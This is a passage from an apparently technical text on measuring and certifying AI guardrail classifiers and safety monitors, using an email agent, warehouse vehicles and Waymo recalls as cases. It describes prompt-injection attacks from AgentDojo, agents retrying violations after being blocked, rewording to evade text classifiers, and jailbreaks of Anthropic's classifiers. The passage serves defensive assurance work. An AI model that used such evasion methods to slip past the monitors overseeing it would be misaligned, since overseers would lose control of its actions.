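So far, the threshold has been fixed before the test. Conformal risk control instead uses labelled demands to choose it. Ray applies the method to a judge that gives each proposed action a risk score, with the gate blocking any action that scores at or above the threshold. The inputs are the judge's scores for *n* known violations and a target miss rate δ. The engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest, computes

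*k* = ⌊(*n* + 1)δ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score. If *k* is zero, the gate blocks everything.

With 99 violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The gate misses a new violation only if it scores below that threshold. If the new violation is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint probability, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it takes one of the lowest five, which has a 5% chance. This result doesn't depend on how good the judge is or how its scores are distributed, but a poor judge will have a low threshold and block many harmless actions.

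The guarantee is an average over all the sets of violations that the engineer might have collected, so the miss rate from a particular set can be higher. To meet a target of one miss in 36,500 on average, the company needs only 36,499 violating emails, a third of the 109,000 in the earlier calculation, and sets the threshold at their lowest score. But the chance that the resulting miss rate exceeds the target is (1 − 1/36,500)^36,499, or 37%. With 109,000 emails and the threshold again at the lowest score, that chance falls to 5%, so a company that wants confidence in the particular classifier it installs needs the larger number.

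The guarantee is also an average over types of violation. A gate can meet a 5% target overall and still miss every email that describes somebody's health, if such emails are rare enough. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which fails if the emails change after calibration or an attacker chooses their wording.

For tasks with many steps, Ray divides the target by the number of steps. With 50 steps and a 5% limit per task, each step gets 0.1%, and the engineer needs at least 999 violations to get a threshold that doesn't block everything. Alternatively, the engineer can calibrate on whole tasks and count a task as unsafe if the gate lets through any violation in it. The target then stays at 5%, so as few as 19 tasks can be enough, but whole recorded tasks must be exchangeable with future ones.

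### Twenty-three judges and 35 violations

Ray tried the method on 23 judges, including general language models and a model built as a guardrail. The test set had 132 written instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations. Ray repeatedly split the set in half, chose the threshold on one half and measured the errors on the other. At a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything.

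The size of the data set fully explains this result, and a perfect judge would have had the same one. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18. With 18, (*n* + 1)δ is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so the rule blocks everything regardless of the scores. A usable threshold at 5% requires at least 19 violations. Ray acknowledges that the cause is too few violations.

At a target of 10%, *k* is 1 and the scores start to matter. Gemma-2-9B, an open model that Ray used as the reference, missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests. At a looser target of 20%, the same judge missed 14%, but the sample was so small that the upper bound on its miss rate was 26%, so the test doesn't show that it met the target.

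Larger sets don't eliminate false alarms. On AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, a 7-billion-parameter judge calibrated to 10% missed 7% of the harmful tasks and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. On 60 example actions that Ray put together, the same judge missed 6% of the harmful actions and blocked only 3% of the harmless ones. Because false alarm rates can differ this much between datasets, the company should measure its judge on its own emails.

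### Testing with the gate in place

These tests use a fixed list of cases, but a real agent can respond to being blocked. If the guardrail stops an email containing a customer's passport number, the agent may rewrite it and try again. If it tries each violating email up to five times, the company's 100 demands a day become as many as 500. To keep to one leak a year, the permitted miss rate must fall from 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the guardrail must then pass a test of about 550,000 emails without a miss. The rewritten emails may also be harder to recognise than the originals.

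Ray proves that no test of an agent without the gate can show how much blocking it needs to stay safe. Two agents can behave identically when nothing blocks them, and get identical scores from the judge, but respond differently to a block. If the first gives up and the second proposes a new violation, the second needs more blocking to stay safe, but you can't tell the two apart from records made without the gate.

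Ray uses a small worked model to show that a gate can also block fewer harmless proposals if it keeps earlier scores. In the model, the agent gets a second attempt after a block, and all second proposals receive the same score. However, 60% of them are violations if the first proposal scored high, and only 2% if it scored low. With the risk of a violation limited to 5%, a gate that keeps the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the attempt number.

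Ray also ran a small open model as an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a gate. These are the runs in which the stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 while blocking 78% of the agent's calls. With a more lenient gate, which blocked 12% of calls, 30 attacks succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance. In the 560 episodes that involved office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so they provide no evidence of protection. The stricter gate still reduced the share of office tasks completed from 26% to 16%.

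To compare individual episodes, Ray reran the other 389 with and without the stricter gate. This time 38 attacks succeeded without the gate and 9 with it. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 episodes, both times in 4, and only with the gate in 5. The gate thus failed to stop 4 of the 38 attacks that succeeded without it, or about one in ten. With only 38 such attacks, the 95% upper bound on that share is 22%.

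The experiment doesn't establish that the gate caused any of the five new attacks. Ray's explanation, that the gate blocked one action and so led the agent into a different attack, is plausible. But outcomes also varied without a gate. The same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second, so at least seven episodes changed outcome. With the gate, the number rose from 4 to 9. With the lenient gate, there were 22 episodes in which the attack succeeded only with the gate and 29 in which it succeeded only without it. To separate the gate's effect from this variation, a tester should also run the agent twice without the gate and count how many episodes change outcome.

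Episodes are easier to label than single actions. AgentDojo records whether an attack succeeded in an episode, but not which of the agent's calls were violations. An agent may read a calendar and look up an address before it sends the forbidden email, and giving every call the episode's label would count those harmless calls as violations. Ray therefore doesn't report a miss rate per call from these runs. The company would have to label the calls itself, including those the agent makes after a block, before it could add them to its sample of demands.

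## Changed conditions and deliberate evasion

Even a very large test measures the miss rate only for the mix of demands it contained. If the mix changes, the miss rate changes too, even when the classifier is unchanged. An operator can watch for such changes and retest. Attackers are harder to deal with because they can search for a demand that the classifier misses and then use it repeatedly.

### How a miss rate goes out of date

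With the scanner and the fences in place, the vehicle's network may miss at most 3.5 people in 100,000. Suppose it misses 1 in 100,000 people in ordinary clothes but 1 in 1,000 in hooded coats. If the engineer tests it in summer, when 1% of people wear hoods, it misses about 2 in 100,000 and passes. In January, when 40% wear hoods, it misses about 41 in 100,000, nearly 12 times the limit.

An engineer who measured the two groups separately can predict the January figure by changing the weights. Even when nobody can predict the change exactly, the miss rate can rise at most *k*-fold if no kind of demand becomes more than *k* times as common as it was in the test. An engineer who expects a factor of no more than five can therefore test against a limit five times stricter, which takes five times as many demands. This bound does not apply if a kind of demand appears that was absent from the test.

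The miss rate within a group can change as well. If the warehouse replaces its camera or lamps, the old miss rate for people in hooded coats no longer applies, and reweighting the groups won't correct it. Moving to another warehouse usually changes both the mix of people and the viewing conditions.

For the email agent, a new office may introduce a new language, and the end of the tax year may bring documents that weren't in the test. The least obvious change is an upgrade to the model that drafts the emails. The old model might have copied details from a customer's record, while the new one describes the customer's circumstances in its own words, which are harder for the classifier to detect. The upgrade can also change the number of violating emails. If the new model drafts 300 a day instead of 100, three times as many will leak at the same miss rate. A measured miss rate therefore applies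 only to the tested versions of the supervised model and the classifier.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 of its driverless taxis because they could enter closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It had already recalled much of its fleet in June for driving into freeway construction zones.

Waymo gave the history of the earlier recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was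 under way. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the software four days later.

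Closed-lane incidents continued after the fix. Rivers reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes one case in early November in which three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

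Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy. That explanation does not establish whether the cars failed to recognise the closures, which belongs to *M* in the inequality for unprotected demands, or recognised them and responded wrongly, which belongs to *F*. Changed conditions are a plausible cause, since road crews set up closures in many ways and move them often, but nobody has shown publicly that unfamiliar layouts caused the autumn incidents.

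All thirteen events in April and May happened on three days, with one, five and seven events, which suggests a systematic failure. When one car's software misreads a closure, other cars running the same software will probably misread it too. The number of different closures that the fleet has passed safely is therefore better evidence than the number of cars or miles. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but most of the miles behind that figure involve no closure, so the average can be good despite these failures.

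Two other Waymo recalls concerned how the cars responded rather than what they detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a later software update failed to stop cars from passing school buses, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

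The safety engineer Koopman made a similar complaint in June in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. With floods, school buses and construction zones, Waymo in each case kept operating after a quick fix, and further incidents followed. Koopman asked what had changed to make the next fix more credible, which is a fair question given the autumn incidents.

### Conditions that somebody can check

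An operator's first protection is to state the conditions under which the measured miss rate applies and to stop relying on the classifier outside them. For each condition, someone has to decide how the system will detect that it no longer holds and what will happen then. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim remedy after the flooding incidents.

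Such a restriction can depend on the same perception that failed. A rule that keeps cars out of construction zones does little if the cars can't recognise the zones. A schedule of planned closures helps, but it won't include one that a crew set up an hour ago, and Koopman doubts that a company can track every hazard on the road in real time. A car can obey a ban on all freeways by checking its map, without having to recognise a cone, but Waymo loses a great deal of legitimate business under such a ban.

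In the warehouse, a light meter can signal the controller when the aisle is darker than in the test, and software can check the camera model and network version at start-up. There is no similarly simple check for how many people are wearing hooded coats, so the test has to include winter. The email agent's guardrail can compare the versions of both models, the prompt and the threshold with those in the test report, and hold all mail if any of them differs.

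### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Some changes are too varied to list in advance, so an operator may add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. A common design records the network's internal activity on its training images, then measures how far the activity for each new image is from those records. If the distance is too great, the vehicle slows down or stops.

This detector also misses things, so the engineer needs to know how many of the people the network misses would be in images that the detector flags. The detector's success rate on unfamiliar images in general doesn't measure this. Suppose the network misses 100 people over some period, 20 in dense fog and 80 in light haze. If the detector flags 95% of the images with dense fog but only 10% of those with haze, it catches 19 + 8 = 27 of the 100, which reduces the miss rate by about a quarter.

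False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. At ten images a second, the camera takes 288,000 images in an eight-hour shift. A detector that flags 0.1% of familiar images would interrupt the vehicle up to 288 times. The operator can require several flagged images in a row before the vehicle responds, or have it slow down instead of stopping, but either change weakens the protection.

Engineers also can't sample inputs that nobody has thought of. They can reasonably install such a detector as an extra precaution, but they shouldn't loosen the network's target because of it unless they have tested the detector on inputs the network missed.

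### Planted cases as proof tests

For a classifier, the nearest equivalent of a proof test is a planted case, a demand that the operator creates on purpose and knows the right answer to. In the warehouse, someone could push a dummy into the aisle at the start of each shift, with the laser scanner still active. The email company could have its system submit a message containing an invented customer's details, addressed to an unapproved mailbox that the company owns, so that nobody is harmed if the guardrail misses it.

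Planted cases are good at revealing that the guardrail has stopped working altogether, perhaps because someone has bypassed it or loaded the wrong model. With one planted email an hour, a complete failure goes undetected for half an hour on average. At 100 violating emails a day, about two would leak in that time, compared with about 50 if only one email were planted a day.

Planted emails are much worse at revealing a partial decline. If an update raises the miss rate to 1%, each planted email has only a 1% chance of exposing it. The company needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a miss, which takes twelve and a half days at one an hour. By then, about a dozen real emails will have leaked, against an allowance of one a year. Sending planted emails faster helps, as long as they vary, because 300 copies of the same message amount to a single test.

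Planted cases therefore limit how long a broken guardrail goes unnoticed, but they don't lower the miss rate of a working one.

### Auditing what the rule let through

The guardrail's misses are among the emails it allowed, so somebody also has to examine a sample of those. A purely random sample will rarely include a miss. If the miss rate has risen to 1%, one violating email a day gets through among a million. A team that reads 1,000 randomly chosen allowed emails a day will find one every 1,000 days on average.

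The exact part of the rule makes the audit far more efficient. An email can violate the rule only if it goes to an unapproved recipient, and only 20,000 a day do. Reading 1,000 of those covers 5%, so the team will find a leak about every 20 days. If the classifier were still at its limit of one leak a year, the team would have only a 5% chance of finding one in a year. A single discovery is therefore a good reason to hold outgoing mail and investigate.

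The team can further improve its odds of finding missed leaks by reading more of the emails that scored just below the threshold, but it must also read some lower-scoring emails to find leaks that the classifier confidently misjudged. If it knows each email's chance of being selected, it can still estimate the total number of leaks by weighting the ones it finds. A leak in an email that had a one in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 leaks, and a leak in an email that had a one in two chance counts as two.

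The vehicle's laser scanner can record every object that enters its zone. Staff then review the recordings in which the network reported nobody. Workers' complaints and reports of near misses also help, but people report these unevenly, and a worker with their back to the vehicle may not notice a near miss.

### Requalification after a change

The operator has to repeat the test after any change to the classifier, its prompt or the camera, and after an upgrade to the supervised model. For the email agent, the classifier must catch another 109,000 violating emails without a miss. The company can reuse an earlier test set that the developers haven't used to improve the classifier, but each time they look at which emails the new version missed, those emails become less useful as a test.

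A threshold change is simpler. Lowering the threshold can't raise the miss rate on the same demands, because the guardrail still catches everything it caught before. The company then needs to check only the false alarms and whether the agent responds to the extra blocks by trying new violations. If the threshold is raised, the company can count the additional misses using the stored scores from its test.

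Running the old and new classifiers side by side on live mail takes little work and can catch a serious decline. Staff review every email that the old version blocks and the new one would allow. But a month of this yields only about 3,000 violating emails. If the new version misses none of them, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the new version misses at most about one in a thousand of the violating emails the old version catches, which is nearly 40 times the permitted miss rate.

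Showing that a known failure has been fixed may also take more evidence than developers expect. If new software handles thirteen recorded construction zones correctly, that is little evidence that it will handle the next one. To show that cars enter no more than one closure in 10,000, developers would have to test them on about 30,000 varied closures without an error. Waymo decided on the earlier recall on 8 June and resumed freeway service 17 days later. According to Potter, the DMV now wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones before it reopens the freeways. Deciding how much testing is enough will require a numerical definition of "reliably".

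### When someone wants the rule to miss

Functional safety engineers assign rates to failures because chance either causes the failures or determines which inputs reach a flawed system. Malicious acts don't fit this approach, and the current edition of IEC 61508 refers engineers to security guidance if such acts are foreseeable. The IEC 62443 series, on the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 covers highly motivated attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources. These levels aren't probabilities, so an engineer can't multiply one by a demand rate to get expected leaks per year.

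A low miss rate is no substitute for a guarantee. If the email classifier misses one violating email in 36,500, a hundred ordinary violations have about a 0.3% chance of causing a leak. An attacker who can make the agent draft 10,000 varied violations has about a 24% chance of causing one, even if each is no harder to recognise than the ordinary ones. Once one gets through, the attacker can reuse whatever worked, and the miss rate for the next hundred emails may be close to 100%. Rewording a request can't get around the payment cap in this way, because the cap depends on the amount.

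### Ray's bound

Ray extends the conformal guarantee to an attacker with limited means. The attacker knows how the judge scores actions and where the threshold is, and can alter what the judge reads about an action, with a budget, ρ, limiting the size of each alteration. The action itself stays the same and still violates the policy. The robustness margin, η, is the largest rise in the miss rate that alterations within the budget can cause at any threshold.

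Let δ be the permitted risk that a task of *H* steps includes an unblocked violation when nobody is attacking. The engineer calibrates the gate on ordinary violations so that the miss rate at each step is at most δ/*H*. An attacker raises that to at most δ/*H* + η. Adding up the *H* steps gives

risk ≤ δ + *H*η,

with a maximum of 1, since the risk is a probability. For a task of 50 steps and a δ of 5%, the bound works out as follows.

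| Robustness margin η (percentage points) | Bound on the risk per task |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 or more | 100% (no guarantee) |

The bound is close to the exact risk for an agent that attempts a violation at every step. With a miss rate of 0.1%, a margin of 0.05 percentage points and independent steps, the exact risk is 7.2% and the bound is 7.5%.

The engineer can restore the original 5% by calibrating to a stricter target of δ/*H* − η. If the margin η is 0.05 percentage points, the target for each step falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. The smallest calibration set that doesn't force the gate to block everything grows from 999 violations to 1,999, and the gate will block more harmless actions. If the margin is 0.1 percentage points or more, the stricter target is zero or negative, so this remedy is unavailable.

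The calculation requires a proven upper limit on η. Trying attacks can't provide one, because the most damaging attack a tester finds gives only a lower limit on η.

Ray tested one small change to the text, chosen in advance and not tailored to any judge, on the 35 violations from the AgentDojo set. At a fixed threshold, it raised the miss rate by between 20 and 60 percentage points (7 to 21 more misses) for 8 of 11 judges. For the other three, the results were compatible with no effect. The test used short written instructions and a single threshold, so it doesn't give the margin for a gate calibrated on real agent actions. Still, the remedy in the example requires a margin below 0.1 points, and this change raised the miss rate by at least 200 times that amount for most judges.

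Tightening the threshold until no attack succeeds may make the gate unusable. If altered violations can receive any score that harmless actions receive, a gate that catches every violation must also block every harmless action. Ray found substantial overlap between the two groups' scores after the text change.

The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who influences what the agent does. Someone who plants instructions in the agent's incoming mail may lead it to write violations unlike any in the calibration set. Those violations aren't exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the δ in the formula doesn't apply to them.

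### Randomized smoothing

For images, there is a way to prove an upper limit on what small alterations can do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. The smoothed classifier's answer is the one that the network gives most often. If it gives that answer with probability at least *p*_A and every other answer with probability at most *p*_B, then no alteration smaller than

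*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

can change the smoothed answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

With two possible answers, the formula becomes *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). Altering an image by a distance *r* shifts its noisy copies by *r*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the probability of the leading answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *r*/σ), which reaches one half exactly when *r* equals *R*.

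If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the network classifies 99% of the noisy copies as "person", then *R* is about 0.58, because Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. This radius covers a change of less than half a brightness step, on the usual scale of 256, to every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73, which is outside the radius, and a different coat on the person is far outside it.

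The method guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network misses a crouching person in nearly all the noisy copies, the method certifies "clear". On labelled test images, however, an engineer can check for both by counting a demand as caught only if the smoothed classifier detects the person and the radius exceeds the attacker's budget. The share of demands that fail this check is an upper limit on the miss rate under attack for that sample, which is what Ray's bound requires.

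That share has been high on difficult tasks. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images on the ImageNet benchmark at a radius of 0.5, and later researchers reached 71%. The method also takes a lot of computation. If the vehicle processed ten images a second and needed 1,000 noisy copies of each, it would have to run the network 10,000 times a second. Because the computer estimates *p*_A from a sample, each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at one in a thousand.

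### Verifying a guardrail from the inside

In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to prove properties of classifiers that read text. Such a classifier first turns the text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. A final step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The guardrail fires if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers analysed only this final step and left the many layers that produce the representation unverified.

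They collected the representations of 10,000 toxic texts and drew boxes around them, each defined by a lower and an upper limit in every dimension. The final step is simple enough that the lowest score in a box always occurs at one particular corner. In each dimension, the worst-case point takes whichever limit contributes less to the total:

*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight, *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the limits, and *b* is the constant. If the guardrail fires at that point, it fires everywhere in the box.

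For example, suppose there are two dimensions with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. If the first number lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, the lowest total is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. This converts to a score of 0.27, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 doesn't fire on some points in that box. If the second number can't exceed 0.5, the lowest total is 0.5 and the score is 0.62, so the guardrail fires on every point in the box.

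Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three failed for every arrangement of boxes, even with a threshold low enough to catch every toxic text in the evaluation set. This proves that the boxes contain points at which the guardrail wouldn't fire, but not that any toxic text is represented by such a point, and the researchers can't convert the points back into text. A box around scattered data is mostly empty, and its worst corner combines the least favourable value in every dimension, which real texts may never do. The boxes also left out many toxic texts. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of those the researchers had held back to check it.

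They also replaced the boxes with overlapping normal distributions fitted to the toxic representations, and calculated how much of the probability lay above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT's coverage rose to 100% at the more cautious threshold. These figures describe texts that resemble the collected ones, and an attacker has no reason to stick to such texts.

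### Why neither method covers rewording

Both approaches need a region that contains the alterations an attacker might make. For images, a small numerical distance at least guarantees that two pictures look alike. Text has no comparable measure. Replacing a real customer's name with an invented one changes only one or two words but makes a violating email harmless, while an email can be just as much of a violation after every sentence is rewritten. Kezins and colleagues describe defining a usable neighbourhood of texts with similar meanings as an open problem.

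Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by randomly deleting or replacing words, which can guarantee that an answer stays the same when a limited number of words change. A complete rewording exceeds any such limit. Verifying regions of internal representations doesn't require counting word changes, but it assumes that reworded toxic text still falls inside the region. That depends on layers the method doesn't verify.

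Ray's bound therefore has no proven value of η for a classifier that judges the meaning of text when an attacker can reword the text freely. The available evidence comes from people who try to defeat the classifier and report how well they succeed.

### What the laboratories' red teams found

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that screen both the questions people ask a language model and its answers. Their main purpose is to keep the model from helping anyone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers train them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is permitted. In the main test of a prototype, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none of them found one.

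The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised refusals of ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, it cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, who spent an estimated 3,700 hours, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. This result shows that a failed search of one version is weak evidence about the next. It doesn't contradict the failed search of the prototype, because the prototype and the public version were different systems.

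*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's next design. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This is a large improvement, but at that rate the email company would still block about 500 harmless messages a day, five times its limit.

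OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models (2025) measures misses more directly. Testers spent about 1,000 hours producing conversations with unsafe biological content, and OpenAI ran its monitor on 309 of them. The monitor missed four, or 1.3%, which gives an upper bound of about 3% at 95% confidence. OpenAI cautioned that the test didn't show how people would respond to being blocked. At a 1.3% miss rate, even an attacker whose attempts never improved would have a 48% chance of getting at least one of 50 independent attempts through.

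The absence of a universal jailbreak is also a weaker result than the company's personal-data rule requires, because a single leaked email breaks that rule. A classifier can have no universal jailbreak and still let through some answers to some forbidden questions, as the 4.4% in the automated test illustrates.

### What a failed search shows

A red team that finds nothing has shown that certain people, with a certain amount of time, access and reward, didn't defeat one version of the system. Kezins and colleagues write that red-teaming establishes "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". Unlike encounters in the warehouse, hours of red-teaming aren't independent trials, since a tester may spend a hundred of them on variations of one idea.

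If each tester counts as one trial and future attackers resemble the 183 testers in skill and effort, the 95% upper bound on the share who would succeed is 1.6%. Among 10,000 such attackers, up to 160 could succeed, and if just one of them published the method, everyone else could succeed too. Assuming that attackers resemble the testers is also optimistic, because a determined attacker may have more time or better tools.

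The result still suggests how much effort an attack is likely to take, and it allows a fair comparison between two versions if equally capable teams attack both. A successful attack, unlike a failed search, is conclusive because it proves that the system has a vulnerability.

An operator can also make repeated attempts harder. If a classifier misses 1.3% of independent attempts and the operator suspends an account after three blocked attempts, an attacker has a 3.8% chance of success per account, compared with near certainty if attempts are unlimited. The benefit depends on how hard it is to open another account. An outsider who writes to the email agent has no account to suspend, but the company can have the agent stop work on a conversation after one blocked email and pass it to an employee.

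## Assembling the assurance case and judging it

By now the engineer has a target, a design, test results and a list of changes that would invalidate them. Somebody else has to decide whether the system may run, and that person needs a claim specific enough to be proven false and an argument that connects it to the evidence.

### Writing the claim

Suppose the email company tells its customers, "The agent can never send personal data." Nobody could test that. It doesn't define personal data, and it leaves out who might be attacking the agent and what happens during an outage. It is also false as it stands, because the company's policy lets the agent send personal data to approved recipients. A defensible claim for the same system might read:

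> When the agent (model version 7) drafts an English email containing personal data, as defined in labelling guide 3, to a recipient who is not on the approved list, the guardrail (classifier version 4, threshold 0.31) fails to block it in at most 2.2 cases in 10,000. It blocks at most one harmless email in 10,000. Both limits hold with 95% confidence. If the classifier crashes or gives no answer within two seconds, the email is not sent. The claim does not cover tasks in which the agent has read text from outside the company. It lapses when anyone changes either model, the prompt or the threshold, and in any case on 30 June 2027.

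The miss rate is the limit for the design in which a separate review catches nine in ten of the violating emails the guardrail misses. To support that rate, the company has to test the guardrail on about 13,700 violating emails without a miss. To check the false-alarm rate, it can run the guardrail on 100,000 harmless emails, and the guardrail passes if it blocks no more than four. The adversary budget is zero because the claim doesn't cover anyone trying to get an email past the classifier. Because the claim has an expiry date, somebody has to recheck it even if nobody has noticed a change.

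The vehicle's claim has the same parts, with the half-second delay as its response time and a stopped vehicle as its safe state.

Confidence shrinks when a claim combines several measurements. The company's limit of one leak a year depends on both the classifier's miss rate and how much the review catches. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. To have 95% confidence in both together, the company can test each at 97.5%. It then needs about 16,800 violating emails instead of 13,700, and the review has to catch 36 out of 36 emails that the classifier missed instead of 29 out of 29. If a case rests on ten measurements at 95%, confidence in its conclusion might be only 50%.

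### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

An assurance case, or safety case when the subject is safety, sets out why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires the argument to apply to a given use in a given environment. It also separates cases that rest on what a model can't do from cases that rest on controls around a capable model. The email company can use both kinds, the first because an agent that can't open the customer database can't leak it, and the second because the guardrail is a control.

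Engineers usually lay the case out as a tree. Take the claim that the agent leaks at most one email a year. The argument is that an email leaks only if it gets past both the guardrail and the later review. That leaves four smaller claims:

- The agent drafts no more than 36,500 violating emails a year.
- The classifier misses at most eight of them.
- Outages and software faults let through at most two more.
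- The review catches nine of those ten.

Each needs its own evidence, such as a count of drafts, the test report, the fault log and a trial of the review.

Feakins and colleagues criticise a published argument for claiming that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and citing evidence without explaining how it supports the claim. The email company would make the same mistake if it cited only its test report to support the claim of one leak a year. The report could be accurate and the claim still wrong, because the agent might draft three times as many violating emails as anyone assumed.

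A defeater is a reason to doubt the assurance case. It may contradict a claim, cast doubt on a piece of evidence, or undermine the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt, including the context and assumptions that a reviewer might not know. One card for the email agent could record that the company's staff wrote all the test emails, and list the daily audit of 1,000 emails to unapproved recipients as the planned remedy.

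Sixty days of such reading without finding a leak would rule out a miss rate of 1% or higher, at 95% confidence. Ruling out anything above the claimed rate would take seven and a half years. The card should therefore stay open, with the sixty-day result on it, and the assessor can decide whether to accept the remaining uncertainty.

### A complete case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for a learned pedestrian detector, together with its code. The detector is part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a car that exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. The operating conditions are deliberately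 narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The researchers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that takes a learned component through six stages, from defining its scope to deploying it. Each stage ends with its own argument, and the process produces 34 items of evidence, so the case was large even for such a simple road.

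The requirement was to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. On images that the developers had kept out of training, the detector alone missed 165, or 0.18%. With the check for unfamiliar images switched on, the misses rose to 2,927, or 3.2%. (Borg and colleagues divided by all the images, including those without a pedestrian. Dividing by the pedestrians alone gives 3.4%.)

The check made misses almost 18 times as common because SMIRK doesn't brake when an image looks unfamiliar. In the warehouse design, an unfamiliar image slows the vehicle. Borg and colleagues chose the opposite response because they considered needless braking a serious hazard too, one the driver can't counteract. The detector alone produced false alarms on 0.21% of images within 80 metres, over twice the limit, and the check cut that to 0.015%. An assessor should therefore ask whether each added filter makes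 the protective action more or less likely.

The case is a good model in several respects. Its requirements lead to named tests, and a log lists the detector's known weaknesses, including trouble detecting people who are partly hidden. With the check on, SMIRK missed 22% of these people, so it would fail the 7% requirement if that applied to this group separately.

The 7% is the weakest part. Borg and colleagues adapted it from earlier research instead of deriving it from a tolerable rate of injury. It is plausible only because a driver is supposed to be watching the road, and a driverless truck has no such driver. The team also ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all of them, but in two the pedestrian started so close that the car still hit them. If these results were the only evidence, an assessor could conclude only that SMIRK fails to brake in at most 11% of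 such encounters.

### Nine frames in a row

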